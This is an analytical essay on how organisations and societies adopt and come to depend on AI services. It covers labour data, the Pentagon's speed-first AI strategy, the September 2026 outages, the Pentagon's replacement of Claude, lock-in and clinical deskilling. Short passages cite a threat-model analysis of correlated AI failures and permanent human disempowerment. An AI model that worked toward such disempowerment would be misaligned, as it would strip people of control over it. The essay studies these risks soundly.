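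Meng and Chen conclude that adopters as a group gain nothing. Their argument best supports this for the marginal institution, which is indifferent between adopting and staying out. Costs differ between institutions in the model, so those with cheaper AI could still gain. The evidence is also weaker than the word "empirical" in the paper suggests. For example, the 42% rise in the similarity of institutions' portfolios between 2013 and 2024 comes from a simulation calibrated to match real filings.

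In the notation of the accountancy example, trading has a small *g* (the gain at nobody's expense) and a large *s* (the business a lone adopter captures). Its *g* is above zero because some AI trading makes prices more accurate. Most uses of AI have a larger *g*. For example, a hospital that uses AI to spend fewer hours on paperwork still saves those hours if every other hospital does the same.

### Jobs and wages in 2026

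The layoff model predicts serious harm only if AI displaces many workers and they recover little of their income. Companies have announced large cuts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, when its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. But an executive who wants to cut costs anyway has reason to attribute the cuts to AI.

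Broader data show reduced hiring more clearly than mass layoffs. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to the Axios article *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from people employers never hired, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause.

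The strongest signs that AI is affecting employment are among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount.

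The demand premise depends on what people earn instead when a firm dismisses them or never hires them, much more than on which of the two happened. These findings do not measure those earnings. A graduate who takes a job in a less exposed occupation widens the gap between the two groups even if the pay is the same. A shortfall from a pre-pandemic trend may also have causes unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates or overhiring in 2021.

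The labour share, the part of national income that goes to employees, fits the premise somewhat better. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). However, workers' spending depends on the total they receive, which can still rise when their share of a growing income falls.

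Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs, since cheaper production would normally raise profits. They accept that too few workers have been displaced so far for this test to work. Even with enough layoffs, the test could miss the trap. In the seven-firm example, profits end $0.81 million above where they started. Joint restraint would have earned a further $2.25 million, but the firms' accounts would not show that missed profit.

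*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes three views of AI's effect on work: it will hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually, or create new ones. In the layoff model, these correspond roughly to a low η, an η that has time to rise, and an η that may exceed 1. The evidence from 2026 rules out none of them, so it supports studying an automation tax more than introducing one.

### Speed and alignment at the Pentagon

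Governments compete for industry as well as for military advantage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that if only one country taxed automation, it could push automation abroad, so each government has a reason to wait for others to act first. The military rivalry is explicit. On 9 January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued a memo setting out an AI strategy. In it, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins".

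In the memo, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment is how closely a system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it intend. Hegseth does not define the word or estimate either risk, and he applies the same ranking to every use. The seven leading projects range from office assistants for the department's three million staff, where an alignment failure might spoil a report, to agents that support decisions in battle, where one might kill people.

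Several orders put the ranking into practice. The department's AI office must arrange for new models to be available within 30 days of public release, and a vendor's ability to support this becomes a primary criterion for purchases. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to remove. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The AI office must report how fast the leading projects deploy, and future funding will depend mainly on measures of use and effect on missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face budget reviews.

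Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department now measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. This is slightly overstated, because the department also measures effect on missions. But the effect of a planning tool on a war that has not happened is very hard to measure, while user counts are available every week, so officials who must show monthly progress will find adoption much easier to report.

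There is a reasonable case for Hegseth's position. Security approvals can take so long that staff use models that are months or years old, which may be less reliable than their replacements. Trying tools in the field and collecting comments within days can reveal faults that a long review on paper would miss. Delay also harms people if an opponent fields a better system first. Commanders also have reason to reject an unreliable weapon, since their troops depend on it.

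These arguments support faster testing more than accepting weaker alignment. They are also weakest for harms outside the force, such as civilian deaths or an accidental war. If two rival powers both follow Hegseth's rule, each fields systems with more faults and neither gains a lead. This is the same problem the accountancy firms face, with much higher stakes. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows it is well ahead can be more cautious. Hegseth writes that the United States already has a lead over its adversaries, but does not say how large a lead would let it slow down.

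The Pentagon's position had not softened by September. Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the department's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This is an argument against slowing down alone, and it leaves open whether the department would accept a slowdown that its rivals joined and that it could verify.

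Use of GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million daily users by June, according to Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. The figure of more than two million in Graham's headline is for a whole week, so comparing it with the daily figure does not give a growth rate. About two-thirds of the staff with access used the platform that week. According to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, the platform had about half a million "power users", or one in six of those with access.

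Orders from above explain some of this adoption. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, issued under Hegseth's strategy, calls its successful execution "not optional". *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gives an example of work that staff have handed over to AI. Congress uses such reports to oversee the Pentagon, so errors in them would affect more than the office that saved the time.

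### The case that adoption will be slow

The Pentagon's strategy for accelerating AI was its third in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The Pentagon can give orders to three million people, but it has evidently found it hard to change how they work. This fits the argument Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

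People often confuse invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which its use spreads. A breakthrough can suddenly speed up invention without changing how quickly a hospital can retrain its nurses.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They also describe a tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals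 it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in detecting infections that doctors have not yet noticed. Regulators and hospitals that have seen such failures have good reason to test for longer.

Organisations are slow to change even where the stakes are low. Electric motors brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, which required new buildings, different training and more freedom for workers. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI system cannot learn it from documents.

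Narayanan and Kapoor distrust counts of users as a measure of AI adoption. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also question claims that AI has spread faster than the personal computer, because a computer was expensive and a chatbot can be free.

In their more recent paper, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give AI more credit. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they still expect people and organisations to determine the pace of change. If AI designs new drugs faster, for example, patients will still wait for clinical trials. They want to know which of these delays protect people and which could safely be shorter. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended work. In their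 first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

### What AI can do and what organisations delegate

Adoption figures partly support this position. About three-quarters of US firms were not using AI in early October 2026, although the share using it had risen quickly since May. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI for an hour and a half a week. That is about 4% of a 40-hour week, close to the top of the range that Narayanan and Kapoor cited for all workers in 2024, but AI systems have improved greatly since the 2024 survey.

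The Remote Labor Index is a good measure of that improvement, because it avoids many of the faults that Narayanan and Kapoor found in benchmarks based on exams. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

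The expectation that AI would remain poor at practical work for years needs revising. But the index measures capability, and a freelance project is easier to hand over than most jobs because the client has already written down what is wanted and the work requires little knowledge of how a particular office runs.

Whether a higher score leads to more delegation depends on the cost of checking. In a hypothetical case, a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and a careful check costs $100. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer after all. With a success rate *p*, trying the AI first costs on average $120 + (1 − *p*) × $500, which is less than the freelancer's $500 if *p* is above 24%. The average cost is $607.50 at a success rate of 2.5%, $515 at 21%, and $413.50 at 41.3%. A client could therefore ignore AI for years and then have good reason to adopt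 it within months.

If the check cost $200, the success rate would have to exceed 44% to justify delegation, and even the best score is lower than that. Checking is expensive in fields such as medicine and law, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption. Slow adoption in 2024, when AI systems were far less capable, is therefore a poor guide to adoption in fields where checking is cheap. Competition adds a further risk, because a firm can also save money by not checking. It then pays $20 per project, undercuts its careful rivals and passes the failures on to its customers, who may take some time to notice.

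In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

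The 15 months between the two announcements suggest how long a firm can take to recognise the harm done by hasty adoption, even when its own customers bear it and can complain. Klarna kept the assistant, however, and reported in November 2025 that it was doing the work of 853 agents. The case gives some support to both sides, because the company went too far in replacing people but was not wrong to adopt the tool.

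The two sides disagree most about how well the limits on adoption will hold under competition. Some of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are rules, and an organisation under pressure can change its own rules. The Pentagon's monthly board exists to do this, and the testing and certification that Hegseth wants to speed up are the kind of safeguards that slow adoption in dangerous work. The board has no power over laws, which are harder to remove. Staff also need time to learn when a system's answers are wrong, and nobody can waive that requirement. If competition removes the rules faster than staff gain this experience, organisations will adopt AI sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and many will use it badly.

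## What it means for a society to depend on AI services

An organisation that adopts AI too early may still be able to back out, as Klarna partly did when it began recruiting people again. How hard that is depends on who or what else could do the work. Adoption figures don't measure this, so a measure of dependence has to start from what would happen if the service stopped.

### Measuring dependence by withdrawal

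Suppose a service produces value at a rate *V* per hour. When it stops, the adopter turns to its best fallback, meaning the people, skills, tools or second provider that could take over. A fallback usually improves as new staff arrive or engineers connect a replacement, so let *F*(*t*) be the value per hour that it supplies *t* hours after the stop. Recovery takes *R* hours and ends when the service returns or the fallback does the job acceptably. The loss from withdrawal is then

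*L* = ∫₀ᴿ (*V* − *F*(*t*)) d*t*,

or the hourly shortfall added up until recovery. An adopter depends on a service if *L* is large compared with what it can bear and *R* is long. Both are matters of degree.

In a hypothetical example, an AI service answers every call to a company's call centre, which is open 50 hours a week and receives 600 calls an hour. Each answered call is worth $10 to the company. One person can answer five calls an hour, so replacing the service would take 120 people. At first the company keeps 100 of its former phone staff in other jobs, and they could return to the phones immediately. Later it dismisses 90 of them.

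An outage costs $1,000 an hour before the cuts, when the staff can answer 500 of the 600 calls, and $5,500 an hour after them, when the staff can answer only 50. If the provider withdraws the service for good, the company has to hire 20 people if it hasn't yet made the cuts, which takes 4 weeks, or 110 if it has, which takes 26 weeks. If new staff start at a steady rate, the average hourly loss during recovery is half the initial loss.

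| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Three-hour outage** | $3,000 | $16,500 |
| **Permanent withdrawal** | $100,000 | $3,575,000 |

The cuts multiply the loss from a short outage by 5.5 and the loss from permanent withdrawal by almost 36, because they make the shortfall deeper and the recovery 6.5 times as long. A company that judged its dependence by how well it came through short outages would badly underestimate it. The table also overstates the harm of a short outage, since many callers will try again in the afternoon, while few will wait half a year after a permanent withdrawal.

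The loss also depends on how much notice the company gets before the withdrawal. With 26 weeks' notice, it could hire its new staff while the AI was still answering calls. It would pay for both for a while but miss hardly any calls.

After recovery, the company pays 120 people to do what the AI did more cheaply. *L* leaves out this continuing cost because a rival that never adopted AI pays the same wages. The company has lost the savings from AI, but that loss is not part of its dependence, which is the additional exposure it took on by adopting the service and dismissing its staff.

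Becoming dependent can still be sensible. If the 90 employees cost $50,000 a year each and their other work is worth little, keeping them costs almost $4.5 million a year, more than the company would lose from a permanent withdrawal. But the $10 per call includes only the value to the company, and a caller who cannot report a stolen bank card may lose much more. The company has little reason to count that loss when it decides how many people to keep.

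### Use, reliance, misplaced trust and lock-in

The call centre uses AI as much before the staff cuts as after them, so an adoption survey would show no difference. But the company depends on the service only after the cuts. Until then it merely relies on the service, because its staff could do most of the work acceptably without it.

Dependence is a separate problem from misplaced trust, which means believing that a service is more accurate than it is. A company can put too much trust in a service it could easily stop using, and it can depend on one that never makes a mistake. Checking the answers helps against misplaced trust, but it doesn't help a company that has no one to answer the phones if the service stops working. The two problems can occur together, since employees who stop checking may also lose the skill they would need to take over the work.

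Lock-in means that a better alternative exists but leaving costs more than staying. If the call centre signs a five-year contract with a large exit fee, it may be locked in before the cuts, when it could still easily manage without the AI. After the cuts, it could be dependent without being locked in if there is no better alternative to its present AI service.

### One provider, AI as such, and a whole society

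The best fallback for one AI service is often another. Suppose that after the cuts a second provider could connect its service to the call centre in one week. Losing the first provider would cost $5,500 an hour for 50 hours, or $275,000. Losing all AI services would still cost $3.575 million, 13 times as much. Competition among developers reduces the cost of losing one provider by giving the company more alternatives, but it does little to reduce the cost of losing them all, and may increase it by encouraging the company to cut staff.

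A second provider helps only if it keeps working when the first one fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual analysis of routes to catastrophe, points out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions share models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. For example, if two companies run their call-centre services on the same model, a customer that pays for both has less protection than it thinks.

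A society can depend less on AI than some of its members do. A student who cannot write an essay without a chatbot depends on it, but society has a fallback as long as enough other people can write and teach. A society can also depend on AI more than its members do. Suppose ten call centres each plan to hire 110 temporary workers from the same agency if their AI fails, and the agency has 300 workers. Any one of these plans would work alone. If all ten companies lose their AI at once, they need 1,100 people, and 800 of the posts stay empty. An estimate of society's dependence therefore has to assume that everyone loses the service at once, rather than add up the companies' own estimates.

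A society can depend very heavily on AI services without having permanently lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as humanity losing both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. They note that delegating work to AI does not establish disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A society with a recovery time of ten years would be in serious trouble if its AI services stopped, but it could still choose to spend those ten years replacing them. In the worst case, a society would have no one left who could start that work.

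### The comparison with electricity and writing

Cities already depend on electricity more heavily than on any AI service. When the power fails, payments and traffic lights stop almost at once, and water pumps and refrigeration soon follow. Few people see this as a reason to give up the grid, since its benefits are very large, hospitals have generators, and engineers know how to restart the system. Old appliances also work with electricity from a new power station. A supplier normally has to serve every paying customer and has no say in how they use the power.

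Societies depend even more on writing, because a modern state could not run its courts or collect its taxes from memory. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objected that writing would make people forgetful. The king may have been right about memory, yet almost everyone now considers the exchange worthwhile. Writing also has no provider that could withdraw it, raise its price or change the meaning of the letters overnight.

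Because AI services make judgements, their faults can stay hidden. Everyone notices a power cut, but a system that assesses insurance claims can get worse while still producing decisions, and the insurer may take months to notice. *L* measures the harm done when a service stops, so it is a poor guide to the harm done by a service that gets worse. It also leaves out the influence of a service that works well. If a council follows an AI system's planning advice for ten years without an outage, that advice will still have shaped the city.

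Users learn from experience which of a model's answers they need to check, and some of that experience becomes useless when the provider replaces the model. The new model may well be better on average. But many organisations receive it at the same time, so a new mistake can reach all of them, whereas a patient whose doctor adopts a bad idea can still get a second opinion from another doctor.

Providers also set conditions of use. This is reasonable because AI can help someone write malicious software, whereas an electricity company has no comparable reason to ask what its customers are doing. But it means that adopters depend on their provider's policies as well as its computers.

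None of these features is unique to AI. Societies depend on doctors, lawyers and accountants, who also make judgements, change their minds and refuse some requests. Much of the difference is that there are many of these professionals and most act independently of one another, whereas many AI services run on a few models. Dependence on AI would look more like dependence on a profession if customers could choose among many models that failed in different ways, and if somebody was held responsible for the models' mistakes.

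### The outages of 3 September 2026

Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok, three of the most widely used AI services, failed within 80 minutes of each other on Thursday 3 September 2026. The times below are in UTC. The starting times for Claude and Grok come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and most of the rest come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). The time of ChatGPT's full recovery comes from the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026).

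| Service | Start | End | Provider's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| **Grok** | 13:30 | About 17:00 for the slowest services to recover | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| **ChatGPT** | 14:43 | 15:17, with further errors until 16:55 | A routing error |

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes, though the outages were not total. Most Claude models had recovered by 15:49, apart from Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026). For ChatGPT alone, *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) gives more than 35,000 user reports from the United States and 2,800 from India. The number of people who lost access was probably far higher, since ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users and these figures include only those who reported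 a problem.

Nobody has confirmed a common cause. One possible link is that developers rent computers from each other. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre from the same group for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A fault at one developer's site could therefore stop a rival's model. But Anthropic did not name an outside provider when it explained the failure, and its status page puts its first errors seven minutes before Grok's. The public status pages of Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare showed no major incident either, according to CircleID.

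Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to fail together, as Walker (2026) observed that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway*. If each service had one three-hour outage a week, at random and independently of the others, all three outages would overlap about once every 20 years. With one outage a month each, they would overlap about once every 1,600 years. Real outages are probably less random, because demand peaks during working hours, which is also when engineers make changes. The calculation is a reason to look for a shared weakness, but it cannot show that one exists.

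One service's outage could also have disrupted others, because people who cannot reach one chatbot try another and can overload it. Users reported trouble with Google's Gemini during the same hours, which would fit this explanation, but Google never reported an outage, and the complaints could have had other causes.

The accounts from Xinhua, CircleID and Monitor describe disrupted access but no lasting harm. Monitor remarked that the world had not stopped, although programmers had to write their own code again. The outages came in the middle of the working day in the eastern United States and in the late afternoon in much of Europe, so they were a reasonable test of how offices cope without these services for a few hours. Much office work can wait that long. Companies also rarely publicise their losses, and reports from the same day or the next would not include harm that took weeks to appear.

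This was mostly reliance, at least over three hours. Because several providers failed together, the outages came closer to testing dependence on AI itself than a failure at one provider does. A customer whose backup for Claude was ChatGPT was affected in much the same way whether or not the two failures had a common cause. But other models were still available, including those that organisations run on their own computers, so the test was incomplete. The outages were also far too short to show what would happen to a company that had dismissed the people who used to do the work.

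### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The Pentagon's experience in 2026 involved a much longer withdrawal. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the security requirements for the department's classified networks, and for more than a year Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run there. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and argued that existing laws and policies already restricted both uses, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

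Anthropic refused to drop its conditions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out (WBHM, *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*). CBS News adds that only the Pentagon received up to six months and other agencies had to stop at once, which suggests that officials knew the military could not stop using Claude immediately. Strikes on Iran began that weekend, and two sources told CBS that the military used Claude in them.

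On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The deadline was therefore 2 September.

Whether 180 days was enough depended on the part of the job. Installing a different model on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and a source close to the software company Palantir called it simple. But the new model must first pass security reviews, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

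Users and contractors who spoke to Air Force Times expected replacing Claude to be slow. One contractor thought recertifying the systems built on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, because people had used Anthropic's coding tool to create many of its prompts and workflows. Developers would lose the agents they had set up to search large amounts of data.

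Retraining is harder to schedule. People who have used one model for months know which of its answers to double-check, so the most experienced users had the most to relearn. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, worried that it would rise slightly at first because staff would check for Claude's typical errors while its replacement made different ones.

Some people resisted the change. An official told Air Force Times that in some cases staff had gone back to searching data by hand with tools such as Excel. Others delayed because they were still building automated tasks with Claude, and a chief information officer at one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement. These reactions show that Claude was useful and that switching was a nuisance. They are weaker evidence of dependence, because staff who prefer a tool have reason to exaggerate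 how hard it would be to lose.

The change took about seven months. On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had moved "months ago". In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (republished by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

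Seven months is slightly longer than the deadline and about half of Saunders's estimate. The comparison is rough because Saunders was talking about certifying whole new systems, and the Pentagon may often have needed to change only the model inside an old one. Completing the move also does not mean that the new arrangement works as well. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but he had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and had good reason to describe the change as a success. In the spring, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These two accounts are not enough to establish how much the military lost by switching.

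Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, so the comparison is not a clear measure of what the department gave up. GenAI.mil did not let staff build agents or connect AI to their inboxes. Much of the value of an AI service comes from such connections, and an organisation that changes provider has to remake them.

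The case shows dependence on one provider. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the same classified networks. The Pentagon never tried to do without AI, so its experience is little evidence of how it would manage without it. Michael later said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any model may fall behind its rivals.

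The Pentagon also had an advantage that many adopters would not have. It ended the relationship itself and kept using Claude while it prepared the replacement, so its position was like that of the call centre with 26 weeks' notice. If Claude had stopped overnight in the first week of the strikes on Iran, the military would have had no other approved model on its classified networks, and the loss could have been much greater.

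This is evidence that a large organisation can still change course after building AI into important work. The department removed the only model on its classified networks over a policy disagreement, and did so in the year of a war. But it was changing provider to use AI with fewer limits, which is easier than using less AI because each part of the organisation gets a substitute. The department also still faced some conditions. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from staff and the public.

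### Who may set the conditions

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order that barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains.

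On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering asking the full court to review it. Neither decision required the Pentagon to keep Claude, so it could go ahead with the removal.

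The majority was concerned about dependence on a provider that sets conditions of use. A commander who has planned an operation around an AI system needs to know that it will keep working, and the provider's view of what is acceptable becomes another risk to the operation. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If that is true, its condition protects the military and others from misplaced trust in the product, but it also gives the company some control over what its customer can do. More providers would make it easier for a customer to escape conditions it dislikes, including those that exist for good reasons.

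### When a provider goes out of business

A provider may also withdraw a service because it has run out of money. For example, a company that offers AI companions might go bankrupt and have its platform bought by another company. If the buyer keeps the service running, users can continue their conversations. If it doesn't, society loses little, but a few people may have depended on the service heavily. Someone who wants entertainment can switch to another company's AI companions, but someone who has become attached to one character over months of conversation may find no acceptable substitute. This dependence on a single provider can remain strong even in a market with many competitors.

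A sale that keeps the service running still exposes users to a harm that *L* leaves out. They told their companions private things when one company held the records, and the new owner may acquire those records.

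## How use of AI services becomes hard to reverse

The call centre became dependent on AI through one decision, to dismiss 90 of its former phone staff. Most organisations would lose their fallback more gradually, through steps that can each seem reasonable at the time. Staff lose skills or never learn them, managers stop paying for people and procedures they rarely use, work changes to suit the service, and a firm that stops using AI while its competitors continue is at a disadvantage.

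### Four mechanisms

A hypothetical insurer has 40 assessors, who each judge 2,500 claims a year at a cost of $25 per claim. It adopts an AI service that judges a claim for $5, and keeps the assessors to approve the service's decisions and handle difficult cases.

The assessors' skills decline first. Someone who now decides only a few dozen claims a year without help becomes slower and forgets some of the warning signs. New recruits no longer learn the job by judging ordinary claims, as their older colleagues did. The insurer may not notice for years, because experienced staff still catch the AI's mistakes. When those staff retire, their replacements have never assessed a claim alone.

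An insurer that uses AI to assess claims has less work for its human assessors, so it might stop replacing those who leave, end its training course and cancel its old claims software. Each saving makes sense while the AI works, but only the remaining assessors can train new ones. If each can train two newcomers a year, who can then train others, 20 assessors become 60 within a year, while five take two years to become 45. If none are left, the insurer has to recruit from rivals that may have made the same cuts.

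Meanwhile the insurer redesigns its work. Because decisions now cost little, it promises an answer within an hour and covers small losses it used to exclude, so it now receives 300,000 claims a year. Even the original 40 assessors could handle only a third of them. To go back, the insurer would have to hire 120 people or break its promises to customers. The Pentagon had a similar problem with Maven, where replacing Claude meant rebuilding workflows as well as installing another model.

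Competition then makes it expensive for one insurer to return to human assessors alone. While the AI costs $5 per claim, that insurer would pay $20 more per claim than its rivals. If the provider later raised its price, the insurer would, before the cuts, have gone back once the price passed $25. Now it must first spend $3 million on rebuilding the department. If its managers want to recover that money within three years, going back is worthwhile only when the AI costs more than $28.33 per claim. The provider can charge up to $1 million a year more because the insurer no longer has a department to go back to. A competing provider would limit the price rise.

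How hard it is to reverse the use of AI services depends on the job. Klarna could start recruiting people again after 15 months, but it was recruiting for customer service, which many people can learn within weeks. A hospital that had stopped training specialists would have to wait years for new ones.

### Increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how a market can settle on one technology even if another would have served it better. This can happen when technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them.

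Suppose newcomers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them value A 10 points more than B, and the other half value B 10 points more. Each earlier adopter adds one point to a technology's value. At first, everyone chooses their favourite. But if A happens to gain a lead of more than 10 adopters, even people who prefer B do better with A, so every later newcomer chooses A. In Arthur's model, one technology is certain to take over eventually, but nobody can tell in advance which.

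AI services become more useful as more people use them, because users discover what works and tell each other, software companies build connections to popular models, and schools teach students to use them. Human work can also become a worse option as fewer people do it, because courses close and experienced colleagues become harder to find. In Arthur's basic model, by contrast, the losing technology stops improving but does not get worse.

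Increasing returns make it possible for an inferior technology to win, but they don't prove that one has. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made this point in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) about the QWERTY keyboard, a favourite example of lock-in, because the evidence that a rival layout was better was weak. Similarly, the insurer is locked in to its AI service only if the service becomes worse or more expensive than the insurer's assessors were and the cost of rebuilding still keeps the insurer from leaving.

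### Doctors after working with AI

Colonoscopy is the most direct test of whether experienced people lose a skill when AI helps them. Doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered four Polish centres that had introduced such a system in late 2021. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

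The study was observational, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, lists several weaknesses. Patients may not have been assigned at random to examinations without AI after the system arrived. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find, and the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. The two groups of patients also differed, but the later group included more men, who have more adenomas. That should have raised the detection rate, so this difference makes the result more striking. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after exposure to AI, and gives seasonal variation as a possible explanation for the Polish result.

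A Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

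| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

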